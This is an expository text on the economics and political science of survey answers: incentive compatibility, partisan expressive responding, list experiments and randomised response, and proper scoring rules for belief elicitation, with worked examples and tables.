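In 2007 the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued that respondents' incentive to answer truthfully depends on whether they believe their answers could affect both what they get and what they pay, a condition known as consequentiality. If they believe this, a suitable question can give them a reason to tell the truth even though nobody pays on the spot.

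Suppose a resident is asked whether her town should build a flood wall that is worth 40 to her but would cost each household 50. If she thinks a yes would raise the chance of construction by one in a thousand, saying yes costs her 0.01 on average, so she does best to say no. If she thinks someone else will pay for the wall, saying yes is worth 0.04 to her, whatever price the survey mentions. If she thinks nobody will act on the survey, neither answer affects her, and economic theory can't predict which she will give.

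The argument doesn't hold for every survey. A shopper asked whether he would buy a new product at a certain price may say yes to get it into the shops, since he can decide later whether to buy it. His answer has consequences, but they encourage him to exaggerate. Open-ended questions create a similar problem if people believe naming a large sum makes a project more likely without raising their own bill.

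The limited evidence broadly supports Carson and Groves. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) examined 131 studies and found that consequentiality reduced the bias, as did cheap-talk scripts, certainty questions and choice experiments. The low ratio for referendums in Kanya and colleagues' review also fits the argument. Atozou and colleagues found that formats designed to reward honesty were associated with less bias for public goods but more for private ones. They had not expected the second result, and suggested that hypothetical auctions might confuse people. With yes-or-no questions, the shopper's incentive to say yes could also explain the greater bias.

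Only 17 of the observations in their data came from surveys that explicitly asked about consequentiality. Asking also has a weakness, since a respondent's claim to believe that a survey matters is another unpaid answer, and people who make that claim may take the whole survey more seriously than others do. To test the effect of the belief itself, researchers have to vary the chance that the survey will decide something and tell respondents what that chance is.

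### Risk and patience

Economists also use unpaid questions to measure how people feel about risk and delay. In a list that Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced in 2002, participants make ten choices between two lotteries. The safer one pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payout picks the safer lottery four times and then switches, so picking it more often suggests a dislike of risk. Questions about patience are similar, offering choices such as $100 today or $110 in a month.

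Payment often makes little difference to these choices. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes several recent examples. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues found in 2021 that people made about the same number of safe choices on a Holt-Laury list whether or not the money was real. In 2023 they reported similar results for patience. A meta-analysis also found no significant difference between paid and unpaid studies in how heavily people discount future money.

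A study may find no significant difference because it was too small to detect one. The 2021 study avoided this problem with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference large enough to matter. Older evidence was less favourable to unpaid questions. In a 1999 review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, 26 of 36 studies found that removing real stakes changed the average or typical result on at least one measure. These studies covered many kinds of task. Another review found that real stakes nearly always brought results closer to what economic theory predicted and made them less scattered.

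The contrast with willingness to pay makes sense if people gain something by exaggerating what they would pay but not by misreporting which lottery they would choose. Promising money for a rainforest may feel good or look generous, but neither of two lotteries is an obviously flattering choice. In the earlier model of reporting, v, the gain from exaggerating, would be close to zero for the lotteries. The same reasoning suggests that unpaid answers about generosity will be less accurate, and an experiment discussed below supports this.

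Some unpaid questions about risk ask people how willing they are to take risks, without using lotteries. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, reports of risky activities such as smoking, and paid behavioural tasks such as choosing between gambles. People's answers tended to agree across questionnaires, but their results hardly agreed across tasks. When 109 participants returned six months later, their self-reports had also changed less than their behaviour in the tasks.

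This is a serious problem for the view that a paid choice is always better evidence than an unpaid answer. If someone looks cautious in one task and reckless in another, we can't infer much from either result about how they generally behave. Paying people may make them try harder, but it can't make a few choices between gambles a good measure of a general trait. Stable questionnaire answers can still be inaccurate, though, because a person with a fixed but mistaken idea of herself as adventurous would give the same wrong answer twice. The reports of risky activities were also self-reports, so the same mistaken self-image could have affected those too.

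### Equal averages and unequal effects

Fitzgerald disagrees with researchers who have concluded from the studies of risk and patience that they can stop paying participants. Those studies compare average answers with and without payment, but most modern experiments aim to measure the effect of a change, such as adding a sustainability label to a food. Paid and unpaid answers can have the same average and still give different estimates of that effect.

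Suppose people pay $5 for a food without a sustainability label and also say they would pay $5. A researcher who tests only this version will conclude that unpaid answers are accurate. With the label, people pay $6 but say they would pay $8, because they can express approval of sustainability without spending anything. The label's real effect is $1, but the estimate from unpaid answers is $3. If people instead overstate by $2 both with and without the label, their answers are too high, but the difference between them is still the correct $1.

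Fitzgerald expresses this in an equation. Let D be 1 if the food has the label and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be 1 if the answers are unpaid and 0 if they are paid. The average answer is then

α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃DS

The label's effect is β₁ when people actually pay and β₁ + β₃ when they only say what they would pay, so the error in the unpaid estimate is β₃. If half the participants see the label, the difference between the unpaid and paid averages is β₂ + β₃/2, which can be zero even when β₃ is large. For example, with α = 5, β₁ = 1, β₂ = −1 and β₃ = 2, people pay 5 without the label and 6 with it, but say they would pay 4 without it and 7 with it. Both averages are 5.5, but the unpaid estimate of the label's effect is 3 instead of 1.

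The objection also applies to comparisons between groups. Fitzgerald discusses a study that used unpaid questions to compare physicians' attitudes to risk with students'. The study cited earlier evidence that payment did not change answers on average, but its estimate of the difference between the groups would still be wrong if unpaid questions affected physicians and students differently.

The logic is sound, but it is harder to show how often the problem occurs. An earlier version of the paper, Fitzgerald (2024), re-analysed experiments that had varied both payment and something else. In one, participants divided five euros between themselves and a stranger, and the share they gave away was about 9 percentage points higher when the money was hypothetical. The experiment also varied whose envelope the money started in, and the estimated effect of that change was 9.5 points lower without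 payment than with it. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from roughly 20 points lower to slightly higher, so the data don't firmly establish a difference.

In another experiment, people were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a yogurt when they didn't have to buy it. The effect of showing them the products in virtual reality differed by only about 5 points between paid and unpaid choices, again with a wide margin of error. The unpaid choices may therefore have been biased but still given a roughly correct estimate of the effect. Such differences are hard to measure. By one calculation that Fitzgerald cites, detecting a difference half the size of the main effect takes eight times as many participants as detecting the main effect.

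Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues found in 2024 that people who said they would get vaccinated were much more likely to do so. But an incentive based on donations made people less likely to say they would get vaccinated and more likely to do it. A health authority relying on the survey would therefore have rejected a policy that worked, even though the survey predicted individual behaviour well.

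Reversals like this may be uncommon. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared unpaid answers with the results of five field studies that each tested a small change meant to influence behaviour. The researchers wrote four kinds of hypothetical scenario for each study and put them to 16,114 people in total. The answers nearly always matched the direction of the real effect, but they were an unreliable guide to its size. They could therefore help a government choose which ideas to test, but not calculate whether a policy would be worth its cost.

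Fitzgerald recommends keeping stakes real but making them cheaper. Researchers can tell participants, truthfully, that only some of their choices will count, or that only some participants will be paid. If one participant in ten receives the result of one choice in ten, the expected cost is a hundredth of the cost of paying every participant for every choice. Most studies comparing this with full payment have again looked only at averages, so they don't show whether it preserves the effects experiments are meant to measure.

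## Political loyalty and embarrassment in survey answers

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1 per cent in 1980 to 5.5 per cent in 1988, near the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a national survey, more than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) use this example in *You Cannot be Serious* to ask what such gaps mean. The two parties may really have had different beliefs about unemployment, or some respondents may have used a factual question to express their opinion of Reagan.

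Expressive responding means giving a survey answer that is more favourable to one's party or group than one's underlying perceptions warrant. The respondent can enjoy giving the answer without facing any consequences, just as someone can enjoy promising money to a rainforest in a survey without having to hand it over.

### Cheerleading and biased reasoning

Political scientists explain expressive responding in two ways. Suppose a survey asks a Democrat whether unemployment rose last year under a Republican president. She knows that a local factory closed and that two of her friends found jobs quickly. If she concludes that unemployment probably fell but says it rose because she doesn't want to make the president look good, she is misreporting, which researchers also call partisan cheerleading. Alternatively, her dislike of the president may bring the factory to mind first, and she may stop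 there, conclude that unemployment rose and say so sincerely. Researchers call this congenial inference.

In the model of paid reports above, a respondent who misreports is not being candid, so her report r differs from her belief b. Congenial inference changes b itself and is closer to a lack of effort. Paying for accuracy can reduce misreporting by making a lie cost money, and it can reduce congenial inference by giving the respondent a reason to keep thinking until she remembers her friends. A smaller gap between the parties under payment therefore doesn't show which of the two was reduced.

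The difference matters outside the survey because a voter who knows that unemployment fell can credit the president for it at the polls, whatever she told the interviewer. If her reasoning is biased instead, she may reason the same way when she votes, since nobody pays her for accuracy then either. In that case, her unpaid answer is a better guide than a paid one to the judgement she will act on. Matthew Graham, a political scientist who has reviewed this research, points out that the difference matters less to someone who wants to know what information people have absorbed, because misreporting and biased reasoning both make the parties look further apart than their information warrants.

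Prior and colleagues called their findings "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy". Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, reject the claim about democracy. They argue that the loyalty that leads people to misreport a fact also decides how they vote, and that people who must give up one convenient belief can usually find another to justify the same vote. On this view, someone who says an election was stolen without believing it may still behave as a believer would. Graham replies that behaving this way doesn't make her a believer, and that a measure of belief should not count her as one. He seems right about measurement, but his reply leaves open whether what she privately knows would ever change what she does.

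### Paying for correct answers

Bullock and colleagues tested their model of cheerleading in two experiments. In one, in October 2008, they asked 419 Democrats and Republicans factual questions about politics, and told about half of them that each correct answer would earn an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. They scored answers from 0, the most Republican option, to 1, the most Democratic. The gap between the parties was 11.8 per cent of the scale without the prize and 5.3 per cent with it, a reduction of 55 per cent. They estimated that a correct answer was worth only about 17 cents, so much of the gap came from people who would give up their party's answer for very little money. These figures cover the eight questions on which the group without the prize had shown a clear gap. Choosing questions this way may exaggerate the reduction, because some of the gaps will have been large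 partly by chance.

In the second experiment, in 2012, the researchers offered between 10 cents and a dollar for each correct answer, and the gap fell from 14.5 to 5.8 per cent of the scale. When they also paid a smaller sum for "don't know", 48 per cent of answers were "don't know" and the gap fell to 2.8 per cent.

That last reduction depends on a scoring decision. Bullock and colleagues gave every "don't know" on a question the same score, whichever party the respondent supported, so those answers could not add to the gap. If the people who chose "don't know" had otherwise been as divided as everyone else, scoring 48 per cent of the answers this way would have reduced the gap from 5.8 to about 3.0, very close to what happened. The result still shows how often respondents knew they were guessing, since about half the time they took a small certain payment over a chance at a larger one,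 but it does not show that they privately agreed with the other party.

Prior and colleagues instead measured bias as the percentage of congenial errors, which flattered the respondent's party, minus the percentage of uncongenial errors, which did the opposite. In surveys in 2004 and 2008, this bias was 11.5 points among unpaid partisans and 6.1 points among those who earned a dollar or two for each correct answer.

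The 2008 survey also tested a free alternative, a message telling respondents that accurate answers were really important to the research. This reduced the bias from 9.9 to 3.4 points, about as much as payment did, but hardly made people more accurate. The share of correct answers went from 33.2 to 33.5 per cent, while errors that went against the respondent's own side rose from 28.4 to 31.6 per cent, so fewer of the mistakes favoured that side.

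Payment and the accuracy message had about half as much effect on respondents whose questions named President George W. Bush, although the difference could have been due to chance. Malka and Adelman take this as a sign that the experiments provide little evidence about the most heated disputes. Most of the questions concerned matters such as the size of the federal debt, on which the parties were not far apart to begin with.

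### Answers that respondents must have known were wrong

To show that people misreport, researchers need a question on which biased reasoning can't explain the wrong answer. Donald Trump's first inauguration provided one. His press secretary claimed that the crowd was the largest ever, although photographs showed that it was much smaller than Barack Obama's in 2009. In *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, an article for the politics site Good Authority, Schaffner and Luks (2017) describe showing people a photograph of each crowd and asking which contained more people. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters picked the smaller crowd, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of people who hadn't voted. About 15 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats picked it.

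If about 4 per cent of any group would click on the wrong picture by accident, about 11 per cent of Republicans gave an answer they could see was false. The share willing to do so may be higher, because Republicans who didn't recognise the photographs couldn't tell which answer favoured Trump. When Robert Ross and Neil Levy later repeated the test, more Republicans than Democrats again chose the wrong picture (PsyPost, 2024), although the effect was smaller, according to FORRT's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, an entry in an online register of replications.

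After Republican politicians attacked voting by post in 2020, Enrijeta Shino and colleagues asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and checked the answers against public records. A sizeable proportion of the Republicans who usually voted by post said that they voted in person. Graham re-analysed the data using only people who had voted the same way in each of the last four elections, who were unlikely to have misremembered.

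These studies establish that some partisans lie in surveys. They can't show how common this is, because researchers can rarely rule out that some people believe the wrong answer. For example, many people could sincerely think that unemployment rose when it fell.

### The average effect in 44 studies

The best estimate of the overall size of expressive responding comes from Graham, who analysed the raw data from 44 American studies in the same way. The studies included about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people and tested 52 treatments meant to make answers less partisan. The treatments reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans from about 19 per cent of the scale to about 14 per cent, a reduction of about a quarter.

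Paying for correct answers reduced the gap by about a third, more than the average treatment did. Asking for honesty or accuracy reduced it by about 2 per cent of the scale, as did letting respondents first answer the question they might prefer to be asked, such as whether they approve of the president. These comparisons mix different topics and years. In the three experiments that randomly assigned people to payment or a request, payment worked much better in one and no better in the other two.

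Even without payment, the average Democratic and Republican answers had a correlation of 0.81 across questions, which increased to 0.86 with treatment. Researchers had mostly chosen these questions because they expected partisan bias, so the parties probably agree more on other facts.

The estimate that a quarter of the gap is expressive is uncertain. It is too low if some respondents valued cheering for their party more than the payment, or didn't know enough to change their answers. It could be too high in studies where payment led people to look up the answers. If everyone did so, the gap would vanish even if people had sincerely disagreed beforehand.

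The data also don't settle whether the cause is misreporting or biased reasoning. Both accounts suggest that treatments should have more effect on committed partisans, who care more about their party, and on educated people, who know better which answer favours it. Graham found no clear sign of either pattern. Two studies tested the cause more directly. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood told respondents about the payment only after they had read the question, which gives biased reasoning a chance to happen first. This works only once, because respondents then expect to be paid. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let people choose sources of information before answering and found that payment didn't change which sources they chose. This makes misreporting a somewhat more likely explanation, but people can also reason in a biased way about what they already remember.

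### Two tests with economic forecasts

Recent experiments on economic forecasts have given very different results. In the preliminary paper *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year. They surveyed 1,000 people in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and 1,017 in March 2025, after Trump had returned to office. They promised some respondents a fixed $4 a year later, and others up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecasts were.

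When they were not paid for accuracy, supporters of the party out of power expected much higher inflation than the president's supporters did, and the parties' positions reversed after the election. These were the forecasts from March 2025, in per cent:

| | Mean, fixed payment | Mean, paid for accuracy | Median, fixed payment | Median, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 14.90 | 6.32 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
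| Republicans | −1.59 | −0.55 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Gap | 16.49 | 6.87 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Payment reduced the gap between the parties' mean forecasts by 58 per cent and the gap between their medians by 38 per cent. Rholes and Wabitsch's main result uses a measure that compares the whole range of answers. In effect, it ranks each party's forecasts from lowest to highest and averages the distance between forecasts at the same rank. Payment reduced this distance by 75 per cent in September and 66 per cent in March, or roughly 70 per cent overall. They conclude that most of the partisan disagreement about inflation is cheap talk.

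Graham's own experiment, in April and May 2025, found almost no such effect. He asked more than 2,800 people to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet released, and offered some of them a $2 bonus for a correct prediction (Dolan 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance. People offered the bonus evidently tried harder, since they spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but their written reasoning was much like that of people who were not offered it.

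One likely reason for the disagreement is that a few extreme inflation forecasts can shift an average a lot. Suppose nine Democrats expect inflation of 4 per cent, a tenth carelessly writes 60, and ten Republicans all expect 2 per cent. The gap between the averages is 7.6 points. If payment leads the careless Democrat to write 4 as well, the gap falls to 2 points, a reduction of 74 per cent, although nobody else has changed their answer. Rholes and Wabitsch limited the influence of the most extreme forecasts, but some very high ones remained, since the mean was 14.90 and the median was 5.

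Payment may have worked partly by making people more careful. In September it also reduced the average forecast of independents from 8.44 to 3.41 per cent, and independents have no party to support. Rholes and Wabitsch define cheap talk as insincere answers that should disappear when people are paid for accuracy, but payment should also make careless answers rarer. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because payment had more effect on Republicans before the election and on Democrats after it. Loyalty probably influenced whether a careless guess was too high or too low.

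The size of the bonus seems a less likely reason. Someone with a one-in-five chance of predicting a figure correctly would give up an average of 40 cents by cheering for their party instead, and Bullock and colleagues more than halved a partisan gap with only about 17 cents. Chance may have played a part, since Graham's experiment can't rule out a small effect.

People also had sincere reasons to disagree in the spring of 2025. Binder, Couture and Smit found that when consumers explained how they expected inflation to develop, they mentioned tariffs and Trump most often. A Democrat who thought tariffs would raise prices and a Republican who thought they wouldn't could give different forecasts without either answering out of party loyalty, and paying them would not make their forecasts agree unless one of them changed their mind. The 70 per cent figure is therefore better evidence about unpaid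 numerical forecasts of inflation than about partisan answers in general, for which a quarter to a third is the safer estimate.

### Sensitive questions

People may give false survey answers out of loyalty, or because they are embarrassed or afraid to give true ones. Sensitivity bias is misreporting caused by concern over how an answer will look or what consequences it may have. According to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), it occurs only if the respondent has some person or organisation in mind, thinks they could find out the answer, believes they prefer a particular one, and expects some harm from giving a different one.

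The commuter described earlier, who remembered driving after drinking but ticked "never", may have worried about the police, his wife or the interviewer finding out. If he trusted that the form was anonymous, he had no reason to let that worry affect his answer. But he might have been ashamed to admit it to himself, and anonymity would not have helped with that.

Direct questions can produce very inaccurate answers. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that compared people's answers with what they had actually done. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85 per cent of those that had evaded tax denied it. The errors across studies did not look random, because people rarely confessed to wrongdoing they hadn't committed, and for admirable acts such as voting, false claims were more common than false denials.

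### Hiding individual answers in a group

In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which. Researchers give a random half of them a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list with a sensitive statement added. Nobody can tell from an answer of "two" whether the sensitive statement was one of the two. But if the average count is 2.10 for the short list and 2.35 for the long one, the difference of 0.25 means that the sensitive statement applies to about 25 per cent of people.

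After Kenya's 2007 elections, Eric Kramon used this method to study vote buying. His short list had four items, including seeing campaign posters and meeting a politician. One long list added receiving money from a party or politician, and another added voting for a party or politician because of the money. The list and a direct question gave similar estimates of how many people had received money. But the list gave a clearly higher estimate than the direct question of how many had let the money influence their vote, which suggests that Kenyans were more ashamed of being influenced by the money than of taking it.

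The method assumes that people count the sensitive statement honestly and that adding it doesn't change how they count the others. It also doesn't protect anyone to whom every statement applies, since an answer of "five" out of five reveals that the sensitive one is true of them. Researchers therefore try to include harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

Randomised response hides answers with chance instead. In a common version, each respondent tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If p is the share of people with the sensitive trait, the expected share of yes answers is

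½ + ½p

If 60 per cent say yes, the coin accounts for 50 of those 60 points. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so p is 20 per cent. Only a third of the people who say yes have the trait, so anyone who says yes can credibly attribute the answer to the coin.

However, some people told to say yes may refuse because they don't want to seem guilty of something they haven't done. If one in ten of those whose coin lands heads says no, the share of yes answers falls from 60 to 55 per cent, and the estimate of p falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Researchers can't detect these refusals from the total alone.

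### The price of privacy

Both methods add noise. With 1,000 respondents, the randomised response estimate in this example has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about six times as many people.

List experiments are noisier still, because only half of the respondents see the sensitive statement and variation in answers to the harmless ones obscures its effect. Blair and colleagues calculate that, for a trait that half the population has, a typical list experiment with 2,000 people has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on one of them, roughly halves the variance.

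A biased direct question can therefore be closer to the truth than an unbiased list. The usual way to compare them is to combine bias and random error:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

With 1,000 people, the standard errors are about 5.8 points for the list and 1.6 for the direct question. If the direct question has a bias of 4 points, its typical error is √(4² + 1.6²), or 4.3 points, which is less than the list's 5.8. The list is more accurate only when the bias exceeds 5.6 points, according to a later *Errata* note on the paper. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues analysed, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

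### How large sensitivity bias is

Blair and colleagues estimated the bias in each study by subtracting the list result from the direct result. A positive figure means more people claimed the trait when asked directly. The averages are in percentage points and include any corrections from the *Errata*.

| Subject | List experiments | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | 21 | +14.2 |
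| Criticism of an authoritarian regime | 13 | −8 |
| Vote buying | 19 | −8.4 |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +3.8 |

The average biases for voting and racial prejudice could be due to chance, and there was little sign of bias in questions about religious prejudice or attitudes to gay people. Blair and colleagues conclude that the bias is usually under 10 percentage points. If anything, respondents admitted to more racial prejudice when asked directly, though the researchers had expected them to hide it.

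Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving an average error near zero. Blair and colleagues note that people may hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. Suppose 30 per cent of people in each of two equally sized groups hold such a view, but 20 per cent admit to it in one group and 40 per cent claim it in the other. The survey would get the overall figure of 30 per cent right, but it would also show a 20-point difference between the groups that does not exist.

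The small average biases are also consistent with the Ugandan tax evaders' denials. If 10 per cent of businesses evade tax and 85 per cent of those deny it, 1.5 per cent will report evading. The bias is only 8.5 points, but the survey misses most of the evasion. For rare acts, a bias of a few points can make the answers almost useless.

A more basic difficulty is that list results can themselves be wrong. If people conceal a trait when counting as much as they do when asked directly, the two methods will agree and the bias will seem to be zero. This may explain part of the result for voting, because hiding the answer from an interviewer doesn't help people who don't want to admit even to themselves that they didn't vote. Similarly, the lack of evidence for expressive responding in the list experiments that Graham re-analysed doesn't rule it out, because a loyal partisan can still add one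 to the count for the satisfaction of supporting their side.

Bursztyn and colleagues found that lists and randomised response sometimes failed to improve accuracy in studies that could check answers against individual records. Some respondents find the instructions confusing, and elaborate precautions can make a question seem more dangerous. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend matching the method to the reason for misreporting: strong guarantees of anonymity for people who fear punishment, and lists for those who fear an interviewer's disapproval. For people protecting their own self-image, wording that treats the behaviour as common or understandable may work better.

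Sensitivity bias can also distort experiments if the treatment changes which answer seems acceptable. Suppose 10 per cent of drivers sometimes drive after drinking and 8 per cent admit it. A campaign film shames some drivers into denying it without changing how anyone drives, so only 5 per cent of viewers admit to drink-driving. A researcher relying on the survey would conclude that the film reduced drink-driving by three percentage points.

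## Paying people to report beliefs accurately

Researchers can't observe beliefs, so they have to base payments for accuracy on outcomes. A scoring rule is a formula for calculating the payment from a stated probability and the outcome. A proper scoring rule gives people the highest expected payment when they state the probability they believe.

### The quadratic scoring rule

Under the simplest formula, a forecaster can expect to earn more by misreporting her belief. Suppose a researcher asks her for the probability of rain, r, and pays her r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 0.7, she can expect 58 cents if she reports 0.7, but 70 cents if she says that rain is certain.

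The quadratic scoring rule, which goes back to a 1950 paper on weather forecasts by Glenn Brier, applies the squared deduction described earlier to a payment of one dollar. It pays 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes p, her expected deduction is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain she is. Misreporting therefore costs her (r − p)², the squared difference between her report and her belief, which is zero only when r equals p.

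Small errors cost little, as with the bids for a mug described earlier. With p = 0.7, an honest report earns 0.79 on average and a report of 0.8 earns 0.78, so being ten points out costs one cent if payments are in dollars. Even a report of 0.5 earns 0.75. Larger stakes help, but any smooth formula that pays most on average for an honest report pays nearly as much for a report close to it.

The derivation also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. A report of 0.7 pays 91 cents if it rains and 51 if it doesn't, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 cents either way. Someone who dislikes risk may accept a slightly lower average to narrow that gap. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, her best report is about 0.65 instead of 0.7, and the researcher can't tell her from someone who cares only about the average and thinks the chance of rain is 65 per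 cent. Christopher Chambers, Paul Healy and Nicolas Lambert worked out in a 2019 paper how risk-averse people will misreport under proper scoring rules.

### Paying in chances of a prize

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described a way around this problem, which is to pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money, as Healy and Kagel recount in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui developed the idea in 2013 as the binarized scoring rule, in which the quadratic score sets the chance of winning, say, $8. Since people win either $8 or nothing, those who avoid risk and those who seek it should both want the highest overall chance of winning.

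The table shows these chances for a bet on whether a random draw has selected a red urn or a blue one. The last column gives the overall chance for someone who believes that red is 80 per cent likely. If that person reports 80, the overall chance is 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36, or 84 per cent.

| Reported chance of red (%) | Chance of winning if red (%) | Chance of winning if blue (%) | Overall chance (%) |
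|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 90 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 80 | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 70 | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 60 | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Hossain and Okui found that the binarized rule outperformed the quadratic one. Their participants used both rules, but Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same result when each participant used only one. The binarized rule soon became the preferred method in experimental economics. In theory it works for anyone who wants the best overall chance of the prize, but people have to combine the two middle columns correctly to see which report gives them that chance.

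### When explaining the payment made reports worse

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people behave as the theory predicts by asking participants about probabilities they had just been told. For example, students at the University of Pittsburgh were told that the red urn had an eight-in-ten chance of being selected, and then stated how likely red was. Anyone who understood the question and wanted the prize should have repeated the number.

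About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. All of them read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning $8. One version also showed them the chances of winning for each report, another gave them a calculator that combined those chances, and a third showed no figures. The table gives the percentage of reports that differed from the known probability.

| Version | All questions | Known chance of 50% | Other known chances |
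|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs shown | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| Payoffs shown, with calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 |
| Payoffs not shown | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 |

Detailed information about the reward for honesty thus nearly doubled the rate of false reports. The average false report among students who saw the payoffs was 17 points out, so these were rarely slips of a point or two. When the known chance was not 50 per cent, 28 per cent of these students' reports were too close to 50, compared with 6 per cent when students saw no payoffs. Errors towards the nearer extreme differed much less, at 17 per cent with the payoffs shown and 11 per cent without. In another version, students saw their chances of winning only in the feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 22 per cent in the first two rounds to 34 per cent in the last two.

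The pull towards the centre seems to come from the payoff table, not from dislike of risk. The researchers measured students' attitudes to risk separately, and these did not predict the pull. Lowering a truthful report of 80 to 70 reduces the chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 points if the urn is blue. This looks like cheap insurance, but it lowers the overall chance of winning by a point, which is worth 8 cents. One student explained that he mostly stayed near 50 because it gave him a 75 per cent chance of winning whichever urn came up. He called himself averse to risk, but there was only one prize, so staying near 50 just lowered his chance of winning it.

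No change of formula can remove the temptation. Let s₁(r) and s₀(r) be the chances of winning after a report of r if the urn is red or blue. For honesty to be best at a belief of p, a tiny change in the report must leave the overall chance unchanged:

p s₁′(p) + (1 − p) s₀′(p) = 0

The gain if the urn is blue must therefore be p/(1 − p) times the loss if it is red, or four times the loss at a belief of 80 per cent and 99 times at 99 per cent. Healy and Kagel point out that every incentive-compatible method has this property.

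The bias can change a study's conclusions. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men were more likely than women to enter a number-adding tournament, partly because men were more overconfident about their rank. Danz and colleagues repeated the study using the binarized rule. When participants weren't given details of the payoffs, their reported beliefs showed the same gender gap in confidence. When they were given the details, the confidence gap disappeared and confidence no longer helped to explain who entered, although men still entered more often.

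### Doubts about the Pittsburgh result

Healy and Kagel got very different results with students at Ohio State University. They told participants that a jar held 12 red balls out of 20 and asked for the chance of drawing red. Of those who saw the binarized payoffs, 97 per cent correctly answered 60, compared with 92 per cent of those who saw no payoffs. For a coin toss, 85 per cent of those who saw the payoffs answered correctly, compared with 94 per cent of those who did not, but error rates were still much lower than in Pittsburgh.

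They also had pairs of participants agree on answers in an online chat, which gave some idea of what people believed before they answered. Pairs using the binarized rule gave 671 answers, and readers of the chats found only 8 in which a pair had departed from a belief it had stated. On hard questions, most errors came from confusion. People can keep a reason to themselves, so the readers could have missed some deliberate misreporting.

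Healy and Kagel suspect that the display in Pittsburgh contributed to the errors. Students there moved a slider, which made exact answers harder, and the payoffs changed on the screen as they moved it. Students in Ohio typed a number instead. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends explaining the payment in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window and leaving it off the decision screen.

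He also recommends a price list. Participants choose between "$10 if the urn is red" and "$10 with a chance of q per cent" for each value of q from 0 to 100, and the researcher picks one of these choices at random and carries it out. Someone who believes that red is 80 per cent likely does best to choose the urn whenever q is below 80. This is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure from the mug example, with a probability in place of a price. It depends less on people's ability to combine chances, but an error reduces expected earnings by only half as much as under the binarized rule.

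All such comparisons have a problem, because most people may answer easy questions honestly under any payment rule. Their honest answers therefore don't prove that a rule works. In one test, Healy and Kagel used the faulty formula from the start of this section to pay 60 people in chances of a prize. On the jar question, answering 100 instead of the honest 60 would have raised the chance of winning from 52 to 60 per cent, yet 90 per cent of participants working alone answered 60.

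Two attempts in 2025 to check the Pittsburgh finding were largely inconclusive. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) re-analysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new experiment with 140 people at a conference, using the known odds of the British National Lottery. It ended in October 2025 with eight participants, and the public register gives no results. The safest conclusion is that showing people their payoffs as they answer can distort the beliefs they report, but how much depends on the display.

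### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

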